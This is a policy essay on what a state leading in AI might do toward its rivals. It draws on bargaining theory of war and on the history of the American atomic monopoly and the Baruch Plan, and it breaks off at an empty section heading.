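# What a State Would Do After Winning a Lead in AI

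## The question and the four possible courses

The United States and China are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and much American writing about this competition treats it as a race the country has to win. Winning usually means being first to build powerful AI (systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all of them). The usual argument, which a commentary by the legal research institute LawAI describes and then rejects, is that the first country with such systems will dominate the world, possibly forever, and the others will live under that domination or worse, so America must be first. Comparatively few writers discuss what happens after the win. The government of the state that is ahead (the leader) will then have to decide what to do about states that are behind but can still resist (its rivals).

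In 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asked advocates of racing what the United States would do with its lead. In his scenario, the United States gets to powerful AI a year, or at most two, before China. China's leaders declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. They know that it can be done and can copy or steal much of the method. The United States could hack the Chinese projects as hard as it dares, seek international approval for air strikes on them, share or license the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese systems arrive.

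Choosing one of these options is easier than carrying it out. Gwern also asks why anyone expects a government to follow through, when governments so often prefer "some other, easier, stopgap solution". The people who draw up the plan will probably not be in office when the time comes to act on it. He also rejects "ask the AI" as a plan, because an AI's recommendation changes nothing if the government already finds every workable option unacceptable. He compares this to the position of the United States in 1945. It had built an atomic bomb to beat a German project that turned out not to be a serious rival, and it had no settled idea of what to do next with a weapon that the Soviet Union was certain to want.

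Steven Adler, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, raised much the same problem in 2025. He argued that the competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. If a Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, an American system that could disrupt China's more reliably would be little comfort. He proposes that both countries stop short of the most dangerous systems, with verification that each has done so.

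### Four courses

The answers on offer come down to four, though few of their advocates hold to just one.

The leader can pursue coerced nonproliferation, which means using threats, sabotage or force to stop rivals from acquiring a capability. The hacking and air strikes that Gwern describes are both examples. For a threat to work, the rival has to believe that the leader will act if it disobeys and leave it alone if it obeys. Strategists who favor threats tend to forget the second condition, but a rival that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

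The leader can choose benefit sharing, which means giving other states products of advanced AI, access to it or income from it, usually on conditions. The obvious condition is that the recipient give up its own frontier programme. The doubt is about the years afterwards, because a state that has closed its laboratories in return for access to someone else's model depends on a supplier who can cut it off.

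The leading state can bind itself. Restraint is its decision not to threaten its rivals' survival even when it could. That decision lasts only as long as the government that made it, so some writers also want self-binding, in which the state accepts rules and institutions that limit how it can use its power and that its next president can't simply discard.

The leader can also try to stay ahead indefinitely, perhaps in the hope that hostile regimes will change in the meantime. This requires no one else's consent, and in any given month the leader's government has to do little more than continue what it was already doing. That makes it the most likely stopgap in Gwern's sense. But it may not remain a separate course for long, because once a rival starts to catch up, the leader must either stop the rival, which is coercion, or give up the lead.

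Some of these courses combine naturally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States wait until its victory is plain and then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage as an example of winning without a disabling strike. The deal would share benefits, but China's reason to accept it would be that it had no alternative left. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) proposes a milder mixture of extending the American lead over China, to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage, and developing the verification technology that an agreement between distrustful states would need.

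Other combinations conflict. Sharing the technology itself, rather than its products, helps rivals catch up. Self-binding takes away some of the freedom that makes a leader's threats frightening. And a leader that spends years building the means to coerce will have trouble convincing anyone that it built them only for leverage. So the order of these steps matters a good deal, and anyone who proposes that a leader win first and be generous later has to explain what the rival is supposed to think while the leader is still trying to win.

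### A lead and a decisive strategic advantage

How much a leading state can do depends on the size of its lead. Having the best model for half a year is a much smaller lead than a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which one state can secure the outcomes it prefers against all others and keep that ability indefinitely.

Some people expect a small lead in AI to grow into military dominance, for reasons that Amadori and colleagues set out under the name "dominance doctrine". The process would start when AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good each competitor's existing AI is at that work, so whoever is slightly ahead would improve faster and the gap would widen. The leader would then use its systems to develop military technology: cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, defences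 against weapons of mass destruction, and factories that run without people. Eventually it could neutralise any opponent quickly and with little harm to itself, although it is disputed whether this could ever include neutralising a nuclear deterrent. On this view, a lead of a few months could be enough if it came at the right time.

Any link in that chain may fail. Research could run short of computing power or energy. The new weapons could take years to build and deploy, by which time the rival's own systems would have improved. Amadori and colleagues present the doctrine as one of three that experts hold. Under another, humans lose control of superintelligence, in which case hardly any state could be said to have won. Under the third, AI does a large share of human work without upsetting the balance between states. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than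 You Think* (2025), doubt that being first will settle much, since frontier models are becoming easier to obtain and the advantage goes to whoever uses them best. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, arguing that benchmark leads change hands monthly and give no lasting advantage.

The four courses require different amounts of power. Forcing a nuclear-armed state to abandon a programme it thinks vital probably requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Sharing requires only a product worth having. Self-binding is worth most to the rival before the leader has a decisive advantage, while other states can still hold the leader to its commitments.

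### The American lead in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, but no published estimate puts its lead close to a decisive strategic advantage. Most estimates that measure the lead in time put it between six and nine months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those data stop in December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz 2026), a *New York Times* article of 23 September, reported that Western experts generally estimate the gap at around six months. On 27 November,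 Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Estimates in percent give a very different impression. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding twelve months. By 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.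 China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

These two sets of numbers can both be right. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scores 144.6, about 6 percent below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had already passed 144.6 in April 2025, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was also more than seven months behind. When many strong models have similar scores near the top of a test, a small difference in score can correspond to a long time in development. Months are therefore the better unit for judging what a leader could do before its rival catches up.

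Estimates of the gap are still rough. The uncertainty on each of those two scores is several points. Laboratories release models weeks or months apart, so there's usually no American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the answer depends on whether one compares the Chinese model with the nearest frontier model above it, the nearest one below it, or a smooth line through all of them. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released. Whether America has led throughout also depends on the measure used. According to the Stanford report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have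 trailed the best closed ones by four months. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but that figure compares ways of releasing a model, not countries.

Model quality is only one part of the competition in AI. Kahl and Mitre count five races, including those to use AI in the armed forces and in the economy, and they think the American position is weaker in the races other than model quality. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and services, while AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what this account calls powerful AI) is a goal of only some Chinese companies. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power alone determined the outcome. Its four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while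 Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Chan judges that export controls on chips have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run.

So if powerful AI arrived with the lead at its present size, Gwern's year would be closer to six to nine months. Self-accelerating research might lengthen it, but the 2026 figures don't show that this has happened to the gap between the two countries.

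### The commitment problem

A short lead that might become permanent is hard to bargain over because of the commitment problem: a bargain fails when one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. War is destructive, so both sides would nearly always prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why states that understand this still fight. They hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, or they face a commitment problem.

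Fearon's main example involves a rising state and a declining one. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate later in return for being left alone now. But both states know that once it has grown stronger, it can demand more and the other will have to give way. The declining state may then prefer a preventive attack, meaning war or sabotage begun now because it expects the balance of power to get worse. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken or greedy for conquest, and even if the declining state fears only the peace terms it would have to accept later, not an invasion.

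A simple example shows how this applies to AI. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing. Let everything at stake between the leader and the rival add up to 1. The rival now holds 0.5, and will go on holding it if the leader never gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader does gain one, the rival expects to be left with 0.05. A preventive attack would net the rival 0.3 after all its costs. Write *p* for the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader gets the decisive advantage. Waiting is then worth

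(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0.05 = 0.5 − 0.45*p*

and this falls below 0.3 when *p* is greater than about 0.44. A rival that thinks the decisive advantage more than about 44 percent likely will attack, even though attacking costs it two fifths of what it has.

If the leader promises that the rival will keep at least 0.3 whatever happens, and the rival believes it, the rival has no motive to attack at any value of *p*, because waiting can never leave it with less than 0.3. The leader gives up something by promising this, but it still keeps up to 0.7 and avoids being attacked.

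The difficulty is getting the rival to believe the promise. A rival that puts *p* at 60 percent, and again expects 0.05 if the leader breaks its word, will hold off only if it thinks the promise has at least a 47 percent chance of being kept. If it puts *p* at 90 percent, that chance has to be at least 91 percent. The rival therefore needs more trust in the leader as *p* rises, which is when the leader comes closer to having no reason to keep its word. Making the attack less attractive also helps. If fear of retaliation cuts its value from 0.3 to 0.1, the rival waits until *p* passes about 89 percent.

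Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much a state in the leader's position can credibly promise. It can hand over anything it has today, but it can promise only the part of future benefits that it couldn't take by force, because it would never settle for less than force would get it. In the extreme case, a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could take nearly all future benefits by force, so it can credibly promise very little of them to others, however sincere its present government may be.

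Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than the gains from peace can compensate for. In his simplest version, with patient states, the declining side fights if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning a war and *d* is the fraction of the stakes that a war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, as Δ can't exceed 1. That is reassuring about nuclear war and rather less so about sabotage. Powell's model deals with all-out war and not with a cyberattack on a data centre, but cheap and limited ways of attacking would seem to make the problem worse.

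Two of the usual remedies for distrust do little here. Repeated dealings often keep states honest, because a state that cheats can be punished later. Fearon notes that this fails when the loser of one round may never be able to compete again, which is roughly what a decisive strategic advantage means. More openness about intentions doesn't solve the problem either, because it remains even when each side understands the other's intentions perfectly. In Fearon's account, changing the distribution of power can help, so a rising state may do well to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its neighbours gain some too, as a way to give them less reason to attack it. An AI leader might do the equivalent by handing over computing power or slowing its own programme while its rival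 can still verify this.

The model is a limited guide to what governments do. Fearon applies it to July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. Yet he doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself. Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made it more willing to risk war. The 44 percent in the example is likewise best read as a point past which the pressure to act becomes strong. The rival would also have to guess at *p*, because the leading state can't easily prove how far ahead it is without revealing how it got there. Published estimates of the present gap run from "effectively closed" to nine months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before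 one state reaches superintelligence.

### What to ask of each case

We can ask the same questions about the choices of an American president in 1945 and about a proposal written in 2026. How large is the lead, and how long does it last, or how long do people at the time expect it to last? A rival that expects to catch up in four years has less reason to attack, or to accept a poor bargain, than one that expects never to catch up.

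It matters what the leader offered, when, and whether the leader could take it back. An offer made while the rival can still refuse or do damage has a different value from the same offer made after the rival has lost. Territory or technology is hard to recover once handed over, while a supply contract or a friendly declaration can end with the next election.

The last question is how the rival responded or, for untried proposals, how it could reasonably be expected to respond. It may have given in, built its own weapon, attacked, or signed the agreement and cheated. This evidence is the hardest to interpret, because a rival that stayed quiet may have believed the leader's promise or may have been too weak to do anything else.

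## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1946 it offered to put its atomic industry, and eventually its bombs, under an international authority, but Stalin refused the terms. Some generals and intellectuals wanted to stop the Soviet programme by force or the threat of it, but President Harry Truman never seriously took up the idea. His government mostly kept making bombs and expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did.

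Estimates of how long the American monopoly would last ran from four years to twenty. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior officials in charge of wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), gave various figures and settled on 20 years. The physicist Frank von Hippel, reviewing Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* in *American Scientist* (2010), explains that Groves relied largely on the exclusive contracts that the United States and Britain had signed with most of the world's uranium suppliers. The physicists Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe thought a Soviet crash programme might not take much longer than the Manhattan Project had. They were right,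 but the US government preferred the longer estimates. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956.

A month after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, warned Truman in a memorandum that shutting out the Soviet Union would lead to "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" and urged him to invite Moscow into a partnership. But Stimson had no detailed plan. He had earlier thought that the United States could demand more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union in return for information about the bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider a complete misunderstanding of what the Soviets wanted. When officials discussed his memorandum that September, some thought he was proposing to give Stalin the bomb. Gordin is sure that Republicans in Congress would have punished Truman severely for sharing any atomic secrets.

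### The offer of 1946

Official policy still moved towards international control, partly because the bomb had been a disappointing bargaining tool. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, initially took a hard line towards Moscow but softened it after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. Most of the work was done by a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist.

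The consultants finished their plan, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in March 1946. They believed inspection alone would not be enough. If every country ran its own uranium and plutonium plants and promised to use the product peacefully, inspectors would have to catch each diversion of material as it happened. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

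Countries could keep their own power reactors, using "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Groves and some scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical. The rest of the scheme was sounder, because any bomb required uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for its lessons about AI, think the nuclear supply chain is easier to control than AI's.

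The transition was the difficult part, and the consultants fixed only its first step. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, because no other control would work without that. It would then take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos, the stocks of material and the bombs, on a schedule that governments would negotiate. America would also release information in stages. Other countries would get some theory during the talks, the Authority would get practical knowledge when it needed it, and disclosure of weapons research could wait until a late stage. The consultants didn't say when America would stop making bombs, or whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

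The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that the United States would give up less than it seemed, since its monopoly would end anyway in an estimated five to twenty years. The report acknowledged that early disclosures might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so. But if the plan broke down partway, the main facilities would still be on American soil and the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". It was sensible to reassure Americans of this, but the same assurance gave Soviet readers good reason to worry about a breakdown.

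Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 76-year-old financier whom conservative senators trusted. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made several changes to the plan. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority. It would own or manage all dangerous activities and license and inspect the others. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and its staff would have access to member countries to look for secret work. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the consultants had.

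Baruch's largest change concerned punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against a violator. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters and to impose "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He argued that there would be too little time for a debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the punishment could have included atomic attack.

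Baruch promised that the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over all its knowledge, but only as the last step, after governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set penalties for violations. He gave no date, and he made the promise subject to American "constitutional processes", so Congress could still have blocked it.

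Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the reverse order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, summarised his draft treaty. Countries would outlaw atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. According to another report, *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, starting with the one on poisoning wells. The objection was fair, because America would have disarmed within months and then relied on Stalin's government to prosecute Soviet bomb-makers, even if they were working on his orders.

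On 30 December 1946, ten countries on the Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The United States resumed sharing civilian nuclear technology only in 1953, with Atoms for Peace, after its monopoly had ended.

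### Why Stalin refused

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of how far its atomic research had got and of how much uranium it had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both its cards at the start, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped after the first stages, having learned a great deal and given up very little.

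Inspection carried a further danger for Moscow. American planners found it very hard to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about where anything was. A survey of uranium deposits and atomic plants would have revealed their locations. The United States needed intrusive inspection before it could safely disarm, but that inspection would also have made it easier to attack the Soviet programme while America still had its bombs.

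The Soviet government also doubted that an international authority would be international in practice. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in reality, and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused Baruch of designing "a veiled monopoly for the United States". The accusation was propaganda, but the voting supports it to some extent. Under the report adopted in December, the Commission itself would decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union, which had just lost a vote there by ten to none, could expect to be outvoted again.

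In public the two sides argued mostly about the veto, which was probably the least important of their differences. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause on the veto "unrealistic". Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act with or without the Council's permission, and the ultimate sanction was war in any case. But Baruch had insisted on the clause so strongly that he had little room to drop it.

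Documents from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that Stalin would not have accepted any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. To do that, his diplomats needed to offer an alternative that sounded reasonable, even if no one accepted it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

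This evidence isn't quite conclusive. Gromyko was recalling events long afterwards, and he added that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either. A commitment problem would lead to a refusal based on that belief, so the refusal doesn't show how Stalin would have responded to an offer he trusted. The Soviet crash programme could also have been a hedge, since America too kept making bombs during the talks. Still, Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and no American government could have disarmed without them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. They mention one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

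Truman probably wouldn't have accepted any workable plan either. Soviet troops outnumbered Western ones in Europe, and his advisers counted on the bomb to make up the difference. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda, just as Moscow was.

### The case for preventive war

The United States had a motive for preventive attack in the 1940s even though it was the leader, whereas in the AI scenario the rival has that motive. The American monopoly was bound to end, which made the United States the declining state in Fearon's sense.

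During the American monopoly, several people favored using force, or the threat of it, against the Soviet Union. The air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham called for subversion of the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes on its military. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Eliot's ultimatum had a weakness that would have been hard to fix. To comply, Stalin would have had to open his plants to inspection while the United States still had the bombs it had just threatened to use.

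The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the most surprising advocate, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world government, and a member of one audience remembered him recommending an actual attack. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), a book on why America did not act, takes Russell's reasoning seriously. According to Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester thinks Russell would have carried out the threat, accepting a one-sided atomic war to prevent a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, that reasoning no longer supported threats, so Russell could favor accommodation without contradicting himself. Quester also lists as advocates Groves, Szilard, the mathematician John von Neumann and Winston Churchill, who wanted to force a settlement while the monopoly lasted.

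The practical objections were serious. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering even those. Zaidi and Dafoe put the 1949 stockpile above 100 bombs, and von Hippel puts it at about 200. The stockpile was therefore smallest when the Soviet programme was weakest, and it became large only around the time the Soviets were ready to test.

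A strike on a few atomic plants would probably not have stayed limited. The Red Army had shrunk from 500 divisions at the end of the war to 175, but each had more firepower. It faced 375,000 Western occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 in the rest of Western Europe, excluding Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Soviets would probably have invaded Europe and parts of Asia and held them for at least a year. They put the deaths in the millions, mostly Soviet, but say they have no clear source for these estimates.

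Even a full atomic offensive might not have won such a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a planned opening offensive against 70 Soviet cities with 28 million inhabitants. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control of the population. The officers expected most Soviet citizens to take it as proof that the propaganda about foreign powers was true, and to fight harder. They also expected a psychological crisis that the United States could exploit, and some dissidence among a minority.

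There was also very little public support for starting a war. Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home. Many officials thought they could contain Soviet expansion with alliances, diplomacy and the Marshall Plan's economic aid to Europe, and the military believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a fight. People who wrongly expected the monopoly to last until 1956 or 1965 also saw no need to start a war over it in 1948.

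Quester puts more weight on morality. He argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, also gives American moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason the United States did not attack. This must be partly right, because preventive war was close to taboo in Congress. But the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945, so Americans evidently objected more to starting a war than to bombing cities. Public support for preventive war also grew appreciably after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and an attack would have been more dangerous. If morality was the main restraint, it is odd that it weakened so soon. It seems more likely that the moral objection was easy to hold while few people were afraid, and that fear of a Soviet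 bomb would have tested it earlier if American intelligence had been better.

Quester judges that preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution to the problem of nuclear weapons. After a successful attack, the Soviet Union would still have had its scientists, and the United States would have had to occupy the country, inspect it indefinitely or be ready to bomb it again.

### The Soviet bomb

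Holloway notes in an essay on the bomb and the Cold War that the Soviet atomic effort was small before August 1945. Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies. After Hiroshima he reportedly told the leaders of his programme that "the balance has been destroyed", and he made the bomb the country's highest priority. So the Soviet crash programme had already begun when Stimson warned Truman about one in September.

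Stalin decided to copy the American method. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information from it to Moscow. In 1945 Soviet intelligence also approached the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged Roosevelt a year earlier to tell the Soviets about the bomb openly. The Cold War International History Project (1994) published the secret police chief's report to Stalin on the attempt.

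Some of the help the Soviets received was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb. Groves approved it partly to justify the money he had spent, and mistakenly believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviets printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves removed a passage about a problem with the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

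Groves's main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply and industry. He believed that the country had only low-grade ore and couldn't process it quickly, and in 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin made up for the disadvantage with money and labor. One historian estimates that the Soviet program cost more in absolute terms than the American one. According to War on the Rocks, American intelligence failed to predict the Soviet test of August 1949, although a new airborne system for detecting radioactivity, ready just in time, picked it up afterwards. Truman's government responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952, and the Soviets matched it within a few years. Uranium contracts and secrecy had preserved the American monopoly for four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken.

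### What the monopoly bought

Many American officials believed that being the only country with the bomb, even briefly, gave them power in negotiations, and some called it "the winning weapon". There is little evidence that it did. Secretary of State James Byrnes got little from it in 1945, and the Soviet Union set up Communist governments across Eastern Europe during the monopoly years. In June 1948 the Soviet Union directly challenged the United States by blockading the western sectors of Berlin, and it kept the blockade up for almost a year.

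The atomic monopoly may have restrained Stalin. He lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 with the Western powers still in the city, and he never went to war over it. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, had argued that an atomic monopoly would dissuade a rival from war unless the rival was directly attacked, and the outcome in Berlin is consistent with his argument. But the airlift of supplies explains the Western success there at least as well as the bomb does. The bomb kept the Red Army out of Western Europe only if Stalin would otherwise have invaded, and the American military believed he wanted to avoid a war.

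The Soviet Union made one concession on atomic weapons themselves. In November 1946 Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and by December Gromyko had agreed that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote. The cables Holloway describes suggest that the Soviets conceded this out of embarrassment. Skobel'tsyn had complained in October that their position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification, and Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking it on that point. The concession was limited, since Stalin kept the veto on punishment and continued building his bomb. But he made it in response to an argument at the United Nations, when the United States had fewer than 20 bombs and was not threatening to use them.

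## Negotiating from strength in the Cold War

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States lost its monopoly but still had far more bombs. It could try to settle with Moscow while it was well ahead, or build up its strength and settle later. Truman's government chose to build up first. This policy of making serious offers only after improving one's position became known as negotiating from strength. Aschenbrenner proposes the same order for AI, with the United States holding back an offer to China until American victory is clear. The United States and its allies followed the policy on and off for almost forty years, during which they had several opportunities to negotiate.

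### Acheson's doctrine and NSC-68

Dean Acheson, who became Secretary of State in January 1949, distrusted summit diplomacy from the start. That year he dismissed Stalin's proposal to meet Truman as a "political maneuver", according to HISTORY.com's *United States rejects proposal for conference with Stalin* (2009). By early 1950 he had a doctrine, which he stated at a news conference reported by Time, that agreements with the Soviet government were useful only when they registered existing facts.

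Acheson thought that weak areas were an irresistible temptation to Moscow and that no agreement about them would last. His example was Berlin, where the Soviets violated agreements on Western rights until the airlift made obstruction pointless, as Love (1950) recorded in a State Department memorandum, *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR*. Acheson therefore argued that the West should first arm and rebuild weak areas, creating "situations of strength" from which agreements could grow. Until then he wouldn't take the initiative in calling for talks, because they would raise public hopes in vain and yield results only through dangerous concessions. He also ruled out preventive war, which he considered impossible for a democracy, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

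In March 1950, in his *Speech at Berkeley, California* (reprinted by Teaching American History), Acheson listed what Moscow could do to make coexistence easier. It could accept a united Germany under a freely elected government, stop using its troops to keep unpopular regimes in power in Eastern Europe, cooperate on controlling atomic weapons, and stop trying to overthrow other governments by subversion. Acheson said he was always ready to negotiate but wouldn't play the "international sucker". He denied that the list was a "one-sided bargain", though he said very little about what the Soviets would get. Free elections in Poland or Hungary would probably have ended Soviet control there, so he was asking Stalin to give up most of what he had gained in the war.

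The theory behind negotiating from strength is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950 written mainly by Paul Nitze, the head of Acheson's planning staff. *NSC 68* argued that a negotiator can get terms only a little better than his underlying position justifies. It judged that the American position was getting worse, and that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a disastrous surprise attack. A settlement in 1950 would reflect that weakness. The American lead in bombs didn't help much, because the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to get agreements. A treaty on atomic weapons alone would also have taken away America's main weapon and left the Red Army intact.

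Nitze's group still wanted the United States to look willing to talk. Voters and allies would support rearmament only if they believed that the West had tried to negotiate, so for some time an offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic". The terms had to seem fair to the public, but the drafters expected the Soviet Union to refuse them, since accepting would have meant changing the Soviet system. If the Soviet Union did accept effective control of both atomic and conventional arms but changed none of its other policies, the United States would have to think very carefully about whether to agree.

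NSC-68 came closest to defining how much strength was enough in a passage about conventional forces. It said that once the West could stop or hold a Soviet attack without relying on atomic weapons, it could seek agreements in any order. But the eventual general settlement could "only record the progress" that the West had already made. That is a strange idea of negotiation, because the Soviet Union would by then have conceded the main points, leaving little to bargain over.

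North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Congress soon gave Truman the money for rearmament. American military spending more than tripled within three years. According to a later briefing in the same State Department file as Love's memorandum, the NATO countries' budgets had risen by about half since the invasion, from $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion.

### Bell's argument

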